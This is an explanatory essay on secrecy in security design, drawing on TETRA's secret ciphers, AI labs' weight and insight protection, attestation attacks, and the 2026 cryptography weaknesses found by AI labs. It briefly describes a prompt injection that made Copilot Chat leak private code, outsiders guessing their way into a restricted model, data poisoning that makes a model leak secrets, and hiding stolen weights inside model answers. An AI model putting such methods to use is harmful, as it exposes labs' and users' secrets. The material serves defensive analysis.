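The secrecy directly hid two other flaws. One allowed an eavesdropper to identify individual radios. The other let a false base station set a session key to all zeros if it could predict a random number that the radio generated. The specifications contained no warning that so much depended on this number, and the Motorola radio derived it only from its clock. Murgatroyd told Zetter that every flaw except the one in TEA1 was in the protocol and had nothing to do with the algorithms. That is true of the clock flaw, but Meijer and colleagues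 could see the two flaws described here only after they had the algorithms.

#### Who else knew

Meijer and colleagues were not the first outsiders to get the ciphers. After extracting them, they learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness in TEA1. The Bochum researchers had not warned users and did not plan to publish the finding. Meijer and colleagues think it likely that hostile states had the specifications too.

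ETSI said in July 2023 that it knew of no attacks on working networks. This is weak evidence that TEA1 had not been attacked, because an attacker only has to record radio traffic, which leaves no trace. Murgatroyd agreed when Zetter remarked that an intelligence agency would not announce such an attack.

The researchers told the Dutch national cybersecurity center what they had found in December 2021 and published in August 2023, after a coordinated disclosure. They withheld one algorithm for a few more months. Software updates could make the clock attack harder, but nobody could repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios. To move to another cipher, a network had to update or replace every device, and Meijer and colleagues expected that many networks never would.

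ETSI had introduced three new ciphers in 2022, and at first it kept those secret too. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments had strongly recommended this, and he defended obscurity as "a way of maintaining security". But in October 2023 his committee agreed by full consensus to publish all the ciphers, old and new. ETSI (2023) announced the decision that November, explaining that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s and that public scrutiny allows people to fix flaws before a system is in wide use. ETSI published the algorithms in July 2024. The one for identifying radios is in its *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms specification* (2024).

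Outside analysis followed within months. In December 2024 Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) presented the first thorough public study of TEA3, *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, and described TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 as obviously weakened. TEA7 is one of the new ciphers, so ETSI had again been keeping a weakened design secret. TEA4's effective key length is 56 bits. If testing a key took as long as it did for TEA1, the researchers' graphics card would need about 28 years to try every key, and 10,000 such cards would need about a day.

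An attacker can buy the commercial parts used in an AI lab's weight storage and take them apart, but cannot buy a copy of the whole system.

### How long a group can keep a secret

People can give a design away even if nobody can buy a copy of it. Suppose, as an illustration, that 500 people know how a lab's weight storage works, and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it within t years is

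1 − (1 − 0.001)^(500t)

which is 39% for one year and 78% for three. If only five people hold a key, the chance of a leak is 0.5% a year, and the lab can replace the key afterwards.

The calculation understates the risk because it ignores former employees. If 100 of the 500 leave each year and 100 new people learn the design, 700 people know it in the third year, and the chance of a leak within three years rises to about 83%. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because one break-in at a shared document store can expose the design without any of the 500 doing anything wrong. The 0.1% figure is invented, and the true figure surely differs greatly between a loyal engineer and an employee whom a foreign government has threatened.

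Labs treat that threat as real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a *Financial Times* investigation and the document that Anthropic filed before listing its shares. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. An applicant hired under a false identity becomes one of the 500, with a much higher chance of leaking than 0.1%.

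Many insiders leak without meaning to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "elicitation", in which a spy draws out technical details during a seemingly ordinary professional conversation. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion and they may not realize which details their employer considers secret.

### Suppliers and accidental publication

Companies that a lab does not control also hold its secrets. ETSI depended on every radio maker that held its specifications to keep them secret. AI labs use contractors to produce training data and test models, and these contractors learn the names and locations of the labs' systems. A contractor with weaker security can expose this information even if nobody attacks the lab.

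Owners also publish secrets by mistake. RAND's researchers noted in a 2024 study that unintentional disclosure played a part in more than 11% of reported data breaches in the United States. Anthropic made this mistake before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) states that the magazine *Fortune* learned of the model from details in a database that anyone could open.

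In 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also leaked. This differs from a leak of the plans for a lab's weight storage because customers already had working copies of Claude Code on their own computers. Those copies were hard to read but could be reverse engineered, and the leak saved attackers that work.

How much such a leak weakens a product's defenses depends on where those defenses run. A check on Anthropic's servers, such as whether an account may use a certain model, works just as well after everyone has read the customer's program. But a check that runs on the customer's computer and relies on going unnoticed may stop working once people can read it. Developers who ship such a check should expect it to become public eventually, as ETSI's ciphers did.

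AI assistants create a new way for secrets to leak by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that if a lab gives a coding assistant access to all its code, the assistant's suggestions can reveal code to employees who aren't allowed to see it. Attackers can also exploit an assistant's access. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, leak source code and passwords from a victim's private projects.

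### The guessed address of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company gave access only to about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organizations, for defensive use. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Most of what is known comes from that report and from articles based on it. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access through that job. The group worked out the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it had learned this pattern from information that hackers took from Mercor, a startup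 that supplies AI training services. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and according to the report they had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that vendor. In these statements, Anthropic did not confirm the guess, the contractor's role or the link to Mercor. Bloomberg's live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it does not show how the group got in. Neither article suggests that anyone copied the weights.

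If the reported account is right, both obscurity and access control failed. The group found an address that was meant to be hard to find, or at least that nobody had given them. The system then evidently accepted access that someone had received for other work, when it should have checked whether the person was allowed to use this particular model. The access control failure was more serious, because a proper check would have refused the group even at the right address. An unpredictable address alone would have kept them out only until someone with legitimate access passed it on.

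#### How much a hidden address is worth

Suppose an outsider can list about 1,000 plausible names for a model's address. By Shannon's measure, the address is then a secret of about 10 bits. At one guess per second, trying every name would take about 17 minutes, and finding the right one would take half that on average. If leaked naming habits reduce the list to ten names, about 3.3 bits remain, and trying them all takes ten seconds.

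A random 128-bit address is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take roughly 10²² years, and knowing how the owner named earlier models would not help. The lab can generate such an address as easily as a readable one.

This would explain the timing of the Mythos incident. Outsiders who know the pattern mainly have to guess the model's name, and Anthropic published that name on April 7. The announcement may have removed most of the remaining secrecy within minutes.

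Even a random address makes a poor key, however. Browsers store addresses in their history, servers write them to logs and colleagues paste them into messages. Many people also need to know them. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told *Fortune* that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak was therefore bound to happen. If 2,000 people knew the address and each had the 0.1% chance of leaking it assumed above, the chance of a leak within a year would be 86%. It is safer to treat every address as public and rely on the check behind it.

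### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

Algorithmic insights often lack the protection that model weights get from their size. A two-page description of a training method takes up about 5 kilobytes, while a terabyte of weights is about 200 million times larger.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's 2024 work on weights to cover these insights. They listed 44 ways to steal such insights, using the same nine categories as RAND's report. Of these, 38 came from that report and six were new: watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information. Most of the new methods are useless for stealing terabytes but sufficient for stealing a diagram or a few lines of code.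 Constantin's article mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which suggests that the danger is real.

According to the RAND researchers, how easily an insight leaks depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can observe its effects. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal by eavesdropping. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the finished model, but competitors can notice and copy a broader idea such as the reasoning model. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) is one of the most valuable ideas in AI, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

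Insights also spread to more places than weights do. A lab cannot confine a method to a few servers when it exists in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who developed it. Protecting one of these places does little good if the method leaks from another.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to build a model with it. But the thief can also use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of improvements reduce the computing power needed by a factor of eight. The advantage may be brief, though, since competitors often discover the same thing independently. An insight that a lab needs to keep secret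 for only a month is much easier to protect. By the earlier arithmetic, there is about a 4% chance that a group of 500 people would leak it in that time.

Twenty experts assessed possible attacks at a workshop in May 2025 and in writing. They considered some attacks feasible even for amateurs, such as exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, because these depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. They worried most about attackers recruiting, pressuring or manipulating people. Their ratings are informed opinions and may reflect the makeup of the group, which included three specialists in human espionage but only one in AI research. Experts with an intelligence background thought soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The experts agreed, however,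 that labs need to divide up what their employees know.

### Compartments and their cost

Compartmentalization means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. In RAND's scheme, it becomes stricter over five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A lab may choose, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

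Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical example. One team has developed a recipe for training models with much less computing power. A researcher on the team that selects training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How the researcher gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems could get |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the recipe | The full recipe |
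| ISL2 | Her manager asks, and the other team shares a summary | The summary |
| ISL3 | The other team writes a summary without the methods and sends it through a monitored channel | The limited summary |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, and each team's data has separate encryption keys | The limited summary, marked so that a leak can be traced |
| ISL5 | Two people carry the summary between isolated buildings on a storage device | The limited summary, with no network connection to the recipe |

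From ISL3 upward, compartments have codenames that reveal nothing about their contents. In the example, the recipe belongs to ALPINE and the data work to SUMMIT, so someone who sees either name in a calendar learns little. This is a sensible use of obscurity, because separate permissions still protect the recipe if someone learns what the name means. Predictable model addresses, by contrast, help an outsider who has seen a few of them find the next.

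Compartments reduce the damage from a leak more than they reduce the chance of one. Suppose a lab divides its insights into ten parts and lets 50 of the 500 people know each part. With the same 0.1% chance per person, there is still a 39% chance that somebody leaks something within a year. But each part has only a 5% chance of leaking, and all ten are extremely unlikely to leak in the same year. An attacker who wants everything has to succeed ten times. The benefit disappears if one administrator, supplier or AI assistant has access to all ten.

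The labs already have some barriers of this kind. Constantin reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. These reports show that the labs restrict entry to certain places, but they contain less detail about how finely each lab divides knowledge among the people inside.

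The barriers make research harder. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult if they can't find out what other teams know. At ISL5 people may work in only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and RAND's measures include bans on remote work, limits on travel and even housing on the site. The experts generally accepted that strong protection needs such measures and that they are very burdensome, but disagreed about whether a company's insights justify them.

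Another drawback is that fewer colleagues can spot errors. Suppose each person who reads a design has a 5% chance of noticing a certain mistake. The probability that at least one reader notices it is 95% with 60 readers, but only 34% with eight. A missed mistake in a training method may waste money, while one in a defense may leave a way in that an attacker finds before the lab does.

A separate group of cryptographers, some of them government employees, designed TETRA's original ciphers. Murgatroyd told Zetter that the people running ETSI's own TETRA project did not know about TEA1's shortened key until the group delivered the finished algorithm. By then they were in no position to argue about the design, and the confidentiality rules kept them from warning users.

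A lab can recover some of the lost scrutiny by choosing reviewers for each compartment. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for independent security assessments and simulated attacks on every compartment. If three reviewers joined the eight readers in the example and were no better than them at finding mistakes, the chance of catching the error would rise from 34% to 43%. Skilled reviewers should do considerably better, and only three more people would be able to leak the design.

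## Encrypting weights and verifying the hardware that runs them

A lab that encrypts its model weights has to keep only a 32-byte key secret instead of terabytes of data, because a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key. Computing directly on encrypted weights is far too slow for large models, so some machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Most of the design therefore deals with ensuring that only the right machine, running the right software, gets the key.

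### From the disk to protected memory

The lab encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, typically using AES, a public algorithm. A separate server holds the key and releases it only to machines that pass a check.

Before a machine loads the model, its processor records what software the machine has started. It uses a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as a fingerprint. The record starts at a fixed value m, and each component c that the machine loads changes it to

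m′ = H(m ‖ H(c))

where ‖ means placing one string of bits after another. The final value is called the measurement. It depends on every component and on the order of loading, and changing one bit of the software produces an unrelated number. With a 256-bit hash, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find altered software with the same measurement.

The processor then produces the attestation by signing the measurement with a private key that stays inside the chip. The signed statement includes a random number that the key server has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. It also includes a new public key, whose private half exists only in the machine's protected memory.

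The key server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, which show that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks that the chip's built-in software is current and that the measurement is on the lab's list of approved software. If all three checks pass, the server encrypts the weight key with the machine's fresh public key and sends it. The machine recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

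The main processor encrypts whatever it writes to its memory chips, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Nvidia's H100, the company's first AI chip to support confidential computing, encrypts data traveling to and from the main processor but leaves the weights unencrypted in its own memory. That memory sits in the same package as the chip and is hard to probe.

| Step | Public | Secret | What an attacker with the full design still lacks |
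|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | AES and the file format | The weight key | The key, one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities |
| Attestation | The measurement and the chip maker's certificates | The chip's signing key | A valid signature on a false measurement |
| Check by the key server | The rules and the list of approved software | The stored weight keys | An approved program that will hand over the weights |
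| Release of the key | The machine's fresh public key | The matching private key | A way to decrypt the server's message |
| Use | The method of memory encryption | The processor's memory key | A readable copy of the memory |

In theory, then, a lab could publish the whole design without losing any security, but in practice an attacker who knows the design will target the list of approved software instead of the keys. Anyone who can edit that list can add a program that saves the decrypted weights to disk. Attackers can also target the program that runs the model, because it has to read the weights and a flaw in it may let an intruder read them too. Protected memory keeps out the machine's operator, but it can't fix flaws in the software it protects.

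### Why outsiders need to see the software

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software it stands for. A lab checking its own servers built the software and can calculate the measurement itself, so it doesn't need to publish anything. But a customer who wants to know that a lab's server won't store her prompts receives only a signed number. If the lab tells her that the number stands for a safe program, she is still relying on the lab's word. She needs the program itself or the findings of an independent examiner. States that wanted to check each other's machines would have the same problem.

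Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, around this problem. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the company promised to publish the software image of every version its servers run. It also records each version's measurement in a public log from which it cannot quietly remove entries. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurement appears in the log. If Apple ran a version that copied requests, it would have to list that version publicly, or users' devices would not send requests to it. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

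In October 2024 Apple released tools that let researchers run the server software on their own Macs, along with a security guide and the source code of some components. Researchers still have to reverse engineer the other components. Apple also offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of remote attack. It allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and publishing its image, so a phone may accept software that no outsider has examined yet. However, the log entry commits Apple to that version, and an image that didn't match would be evidence of cheating. Users still have to trust Apple's chips and the phone software that does the checking.

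Other published designs give outsiders less to check. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs released in June 2025, describes how to protect users' prompts and model weights with attested hardware. It can help people build such a system, but a customer can't use it to find out what a particular Anthropic server is running. Nvidia publishes measurements of the approved versions of its chips' built-in software, along with code for checking a chip against them. An outsider can therefore confirm that a chip runs software Nvidia approved, but has to trust Nvidia about what that software does.

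This position is reasonable for a lab that only wants to protect its weights. Publishing the software that runs a model may reveal algorithmic insights, such as a cheaper way to serve it, and the lab can verify its own machines without publishing the software. If the lab also makes promises to outsiders about their data, it has to show the software to them or to reviewers they trust.

### Cheap attacks on protected memory

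The private keys in this scheme are stored inside chips, but researchers have recently shown that someone with physical access to a server can bypass that protection cheaply. De Meulemeester and colleagues, in *Battering RAM* (2025), built a circuit board for about $50 that fits between a server's processor and an older type of memory module, DDR4. The board behaves normally while the machine starts up, then redirects the processor's memory requests. This let them read and change protected memory on Intel servers and defeat attestation on AMD servers.

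A month later, Chuang and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. It requires physical access, administrator rights and under $1,000 of equipment. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the connection to memory can tell when values repeat. The researchers used this to extract the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With those keys, they could pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. They also extended the attack to workloads on Nvidia's AI chips.

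*StackWarp*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the German center CISPA, describes an attack that requires no tampering with hardware. A malicious operator of an AMD server could interfere with a protected program as it ran and extract secrets from it.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What it exposed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | Physical, to DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel; attestation on AMD | Physical attacks are outside the products' scope |
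| *TEE.fail* | Physical, to DDR5 memory, with administrator rights | Under $1,000 | Intel signing keys, and so forged attestations | Physical attacks are outside the products' scope |
| *StackWarp* | Control of the server's software | None | Secrets in AMD's protected virtual machines | AMD released updates |

The vendors are entitled to choose which attackers their products defend against, but they leave out some whom customers especially want to stop. A lab that rents servers from a cloud company uses confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust every technician in the building. A state could also tamper with a server before delivery.

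A forged attestation is most dangerous when the key server accepts any genuine chip. An attacker can then buy a used server, extract its signing key at home and request the weight key from there. If the key server accepts only the lab's own machines, the attacker has to get to one of them inside a guarded building. As a similar precaution, Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and inspects the server again on arrival. These checks matter more now that the equipment for an attack costs less than a laptop.

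The weakness in these systems existed before researchers published attacks on it, and specialists could already see it in the public descriptions. Intel's earlier design for protected memory had stronger safeguards, but they worked only for small amounts of memory, and Intel gave them up to protect whole servers. A state with professional laboratory equipment could very probably have carried out such attacks without the papers, although nobody outside can confirm that any did. The papers mainly helped attackers with less money, by showing that cheap parts are enough.

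Publishing the physical attacks helped defenders less than publication usually does, because the vendors declined to fix them. Customers did learn that an attestation proves little about a machine that a stranger has had the chance to open, and a lab can respond by guarding the building and limiting which chips its key server accepts. On balance, the papers probably helped the labs, because the attackers that labs worry about most had the least to learn from them.

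### The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026

Every row of the first table assumes that attackers can't break the cryptography. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It didn't name the companies or the affected algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the move that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*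 (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of discovery, the algorithms affected, or the cost of an attack.

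Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supported the account. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials also heard from Google, which was less involved, and that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

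#### Which algorithms are affected

The best-supported guess is elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit curves, especially the P-256 curve. This is a form of public-key cryptography, in which the owner of a pair of matching keys can share the public key with anyone but keeps the private key secret. The best published attack on P-256 needs about √2²⁵⁶ = 2¹²⁸ steps to calculate the private key from the public one, so cryptographers say the curve offers 128 bits of security.

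On the day of the warning, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He based this on the NSA telling operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not listing RSA, an older public-key method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack.

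Hurst's objection doesn't explain everything. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA still allowed 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems but made no such exception for P-256, though its earlier guidance included neither. Chrome was also about to stop trusting P-256 for intermediate certificates, which are used to sign the certificates of individual websites, but would continue to trust 2,048-bit RSA for them. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken 2,048-bit RSA. Valsorda is probably right about the curves, but no public paper confirms it.

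No one outside knows how serious the weakness is, either. NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security. If P-256 is now weaker than that, as Garrett suspects, an attack takes at most about 1/65,000 of the computation people had assumed. Chrome rejects 1,024-bit RSA, which rates about 80 bits, but still accepts P-256 for individual websites. Garrett tentatively suggests that this may mean P-256 provides at least 80 bits of security. An attack at 112 bits takes about four billion times as much computation as one at 80 bits.

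### What the weaknesses mean for encrypted weights

The stored weights are probably safe, because they are encrypted with AES, which isn't used for the key exchange, signatures or certificates on the NSA's list. The release of the weight key is more exposed, because it usually relies on public-key cryptography. If an intruder copies the encrypted weights, records the key server's message to a machine, and later calculates that machine's private key, the intruder can use the recorded message to recover the weight key. Changing the key in the meantime doesn't protect the copied weights. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This may be less of a threat to weights than to diplomatic messages, since a model loses much of its value as better ones appear.

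Attestation has a different problem because it relies on digital signatures. Intel uses P-256 signatures, while AMD and Nvidia use P-384. Anyone who could calculate a chip's signing key from its public key could forge attestations remotely, whereas *TEE.fail* needed physical access to do so. For now, the physical attack may well be cheaper for an attacker who can get into the building.

A lab can protect the exchange of keys with a software update. Valsorda recommends a hybrid that combines an elliptic-curve key with one from ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard, so that an attacker has to break both. Signatures take longer to replace. A key server that accepts both old and new signatures is still vulnerable to forgeries of the old ones, so a lab is safe only once its server stops accepting old signatures.

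Hardware may not allow the change at all. According to Garrett, most TPM security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device could change the algorithm it uses to check its built-in software, before they discover that they have to replace the board.

The two labs had expected their own migration to take several years. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, well ahead of the other targets, and to migrate critical systems sooner.

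| Organization | Target for the move to post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027; critical systems earlier |
| Google's recommendation, from March 2026 | 2029 |
| US government, most important systems | 2030 for the exchange of keys, 2031 for signatures |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | January 1, 2031, for the most important work |
| US government, all remaining systems | 2035 |

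The labs' date is plausible for software they control, though they haven't said which systems count as critical. They depend on the chip makers where the attestation algorithm is fixed in a chip, and may have to replace working machines to finish on time.

### Anthropic's separate result on lattices

The main post-quantum standards rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a new attack on some of these problems. The timing led to confusion, but the joint statement describes the weaknesses reported in December as unrelated to this attack.

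The lattice attack needs a large quantum computer. It runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning that its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. It may still be slow at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,000, the new attack is far slower, taking about 2⁹⁹⁰ steps to the old one's 2³⁰⁰. At n = 10,000, the new attack is faster, taking about 2²³⁴⁶ steps to the old one's 2³⁰⁰⁰.

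CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, finds that Anthropic's new attack, at the sizes in NIST's standards, needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. CIRG expects the attack to get better and doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the standards, preferring their highest security levels, and making algorithms easy to replace.

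If 256-bit curves are weak, a lab that adopts a hybrid relies mostly on the lattice half for protection, so confidence in lattices matters more than it did in November.

### Hiding an attack is different from hiding a design

Anthropic handled its two discoveries differently. It gave the lattice result to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published it two weeks later, since nobody could use it against a real system. For the December weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and kept the methods secret. This doesn't violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the design of P-256 has been public for decades and the labs are hiding a way to attack it while people replace it, much as in an ordinary coordinated disclosure. Their secrecy also came with a public warning and working replacements, unlike the secrecy around TETRA, which let customers go on buying a weak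 cipher.

A hidden attack is hard to keep secret for long, however, because other people can discover it independently. Two companies found these weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third group could. If five other groups each have a 5% chance of finding the attack in any month, the chance that at least one succeeds in the seven months to the end of June 2027 is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83%. At 1% a month, it is 30%. These rates are guesses, but unless rediscovery is very unlikely, the attack will not stay secret until 2030.

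Warnings also give away part of the secret. Any codebreaker can see from the NSA's list and Chrome's schedule that 256-bit curves are worth examining, while defenders still lack facts they need. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, an old TPM is still a better place for a key than a disk, but he can't tell whether it does. The agencies could publish a rough minimum cost for breaking P-256 without revealing the method. This would help defenders make thousands of such decisions, but attackers would also learn how good a method they could hope to find.

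Until the migration is complete, the labs also have to guard a secret small enough for one person to memorize. VandeHei reported that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that the administration asked the labs to pause it. He could not establish whether all of them did. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

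A pause in research leaves less to steal. The two labs argue against a pause by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both arguments have force, but they apply to different work. Turning a known weakness into a more efficient attack gives thieves more to steal, and defenders learn little from it because they already know they must replace the vulnerable algorithms. Testing the replacements could reveal that they are insecure too.

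Decades of public scrutiny did not find these weaknesses, but a secret system built on the same mathematics would have had them too, because the flaw is in the mathematics itself. Review cannot guarantee that a system will stay unbreakable in practice. Engineers therefore want to be able to change algorithms as freely as Kerckhoffs wanted to change keys, so that they can replace a broken one without rebuilding everything around it.

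## Limits on outbound data and approval by two people

A lab can slow the theft of its weights and prevent anyone from carrying it out alone. These defenses remain mostly effective when the lab describes them in public, because a thief who has read the description still has to move a very large file or recruit another person.

### How long a theft takes under a cap

An outbound limit is a cap on outgoing data. Even a thief who controls the systems that hold the weights has to get the file out under it, which takes

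time to copy = size of the weights / (compression factor × permitted rate)

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. If a lab caps outbound data at 1 GB a day, a thief needs 1,000 days to copy the model, or 250 days if the weights compress fourfold. With a cap of 10 GB a day and no compression, he needs 100 days. A thief who knows the cap can work out how long he must go unnoticed, but he can't use that knowledge to copy the weights any faster.

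The lab sets the rate and knows the size, but it can only guess the compression factor. RAND points out that models still perform decently with 4 bits per parameter, which would halve the file in this example. A quarter of the weights might also be enough for dangerous capabilities, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size.

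| Permitted rate | No compression | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 250 days | 100 days |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 25 days | 10 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (example for SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 GB a day (a busy service's answers) | 1 day | 6 hours | 2.4 hours |

The rates for SL4 and SL5 come from RAND. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs that people carry out, and several people have to approve each transfer. These conditions make it stricter than the rate alone suggests for a model of this size.

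A cap on outbound data has to cover all accounts and connections together. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, each approved researcher may take out 1 GB a month, and there are at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 1,000 months to take out 1 TB, but a thief who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months, or two with tenfold compression. At SL4, RAND wants one cap over all network connections, enforced by hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth, so an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise it.

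A cap on outbound data does not protect copies of the weights kept outside the systems it covers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well a limit works probably depends largely on the system. A research server that mostly returns charts and test scores can manage with 1 GB of outbound data a day, but one that answers customers can't.

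Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's outbound controls, which it called "preliminary". They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. Setting up the controls also required the company to work out how data was leaving, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

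Anthropic gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take a day or three years. If it published a rough minimum copying time, outsiders would know the scale and attackers would learn little, since an intruder could find the cap by hitting it, at some risk of setting off an alarm.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A lab can't cap a busy service at 1 GB a day without shutting it down. An attacker who controls the server that runs the model could therefore hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by choosing one plausible word to stand for 0 and another for 1. Accomplices posing as customers would collect the answers.

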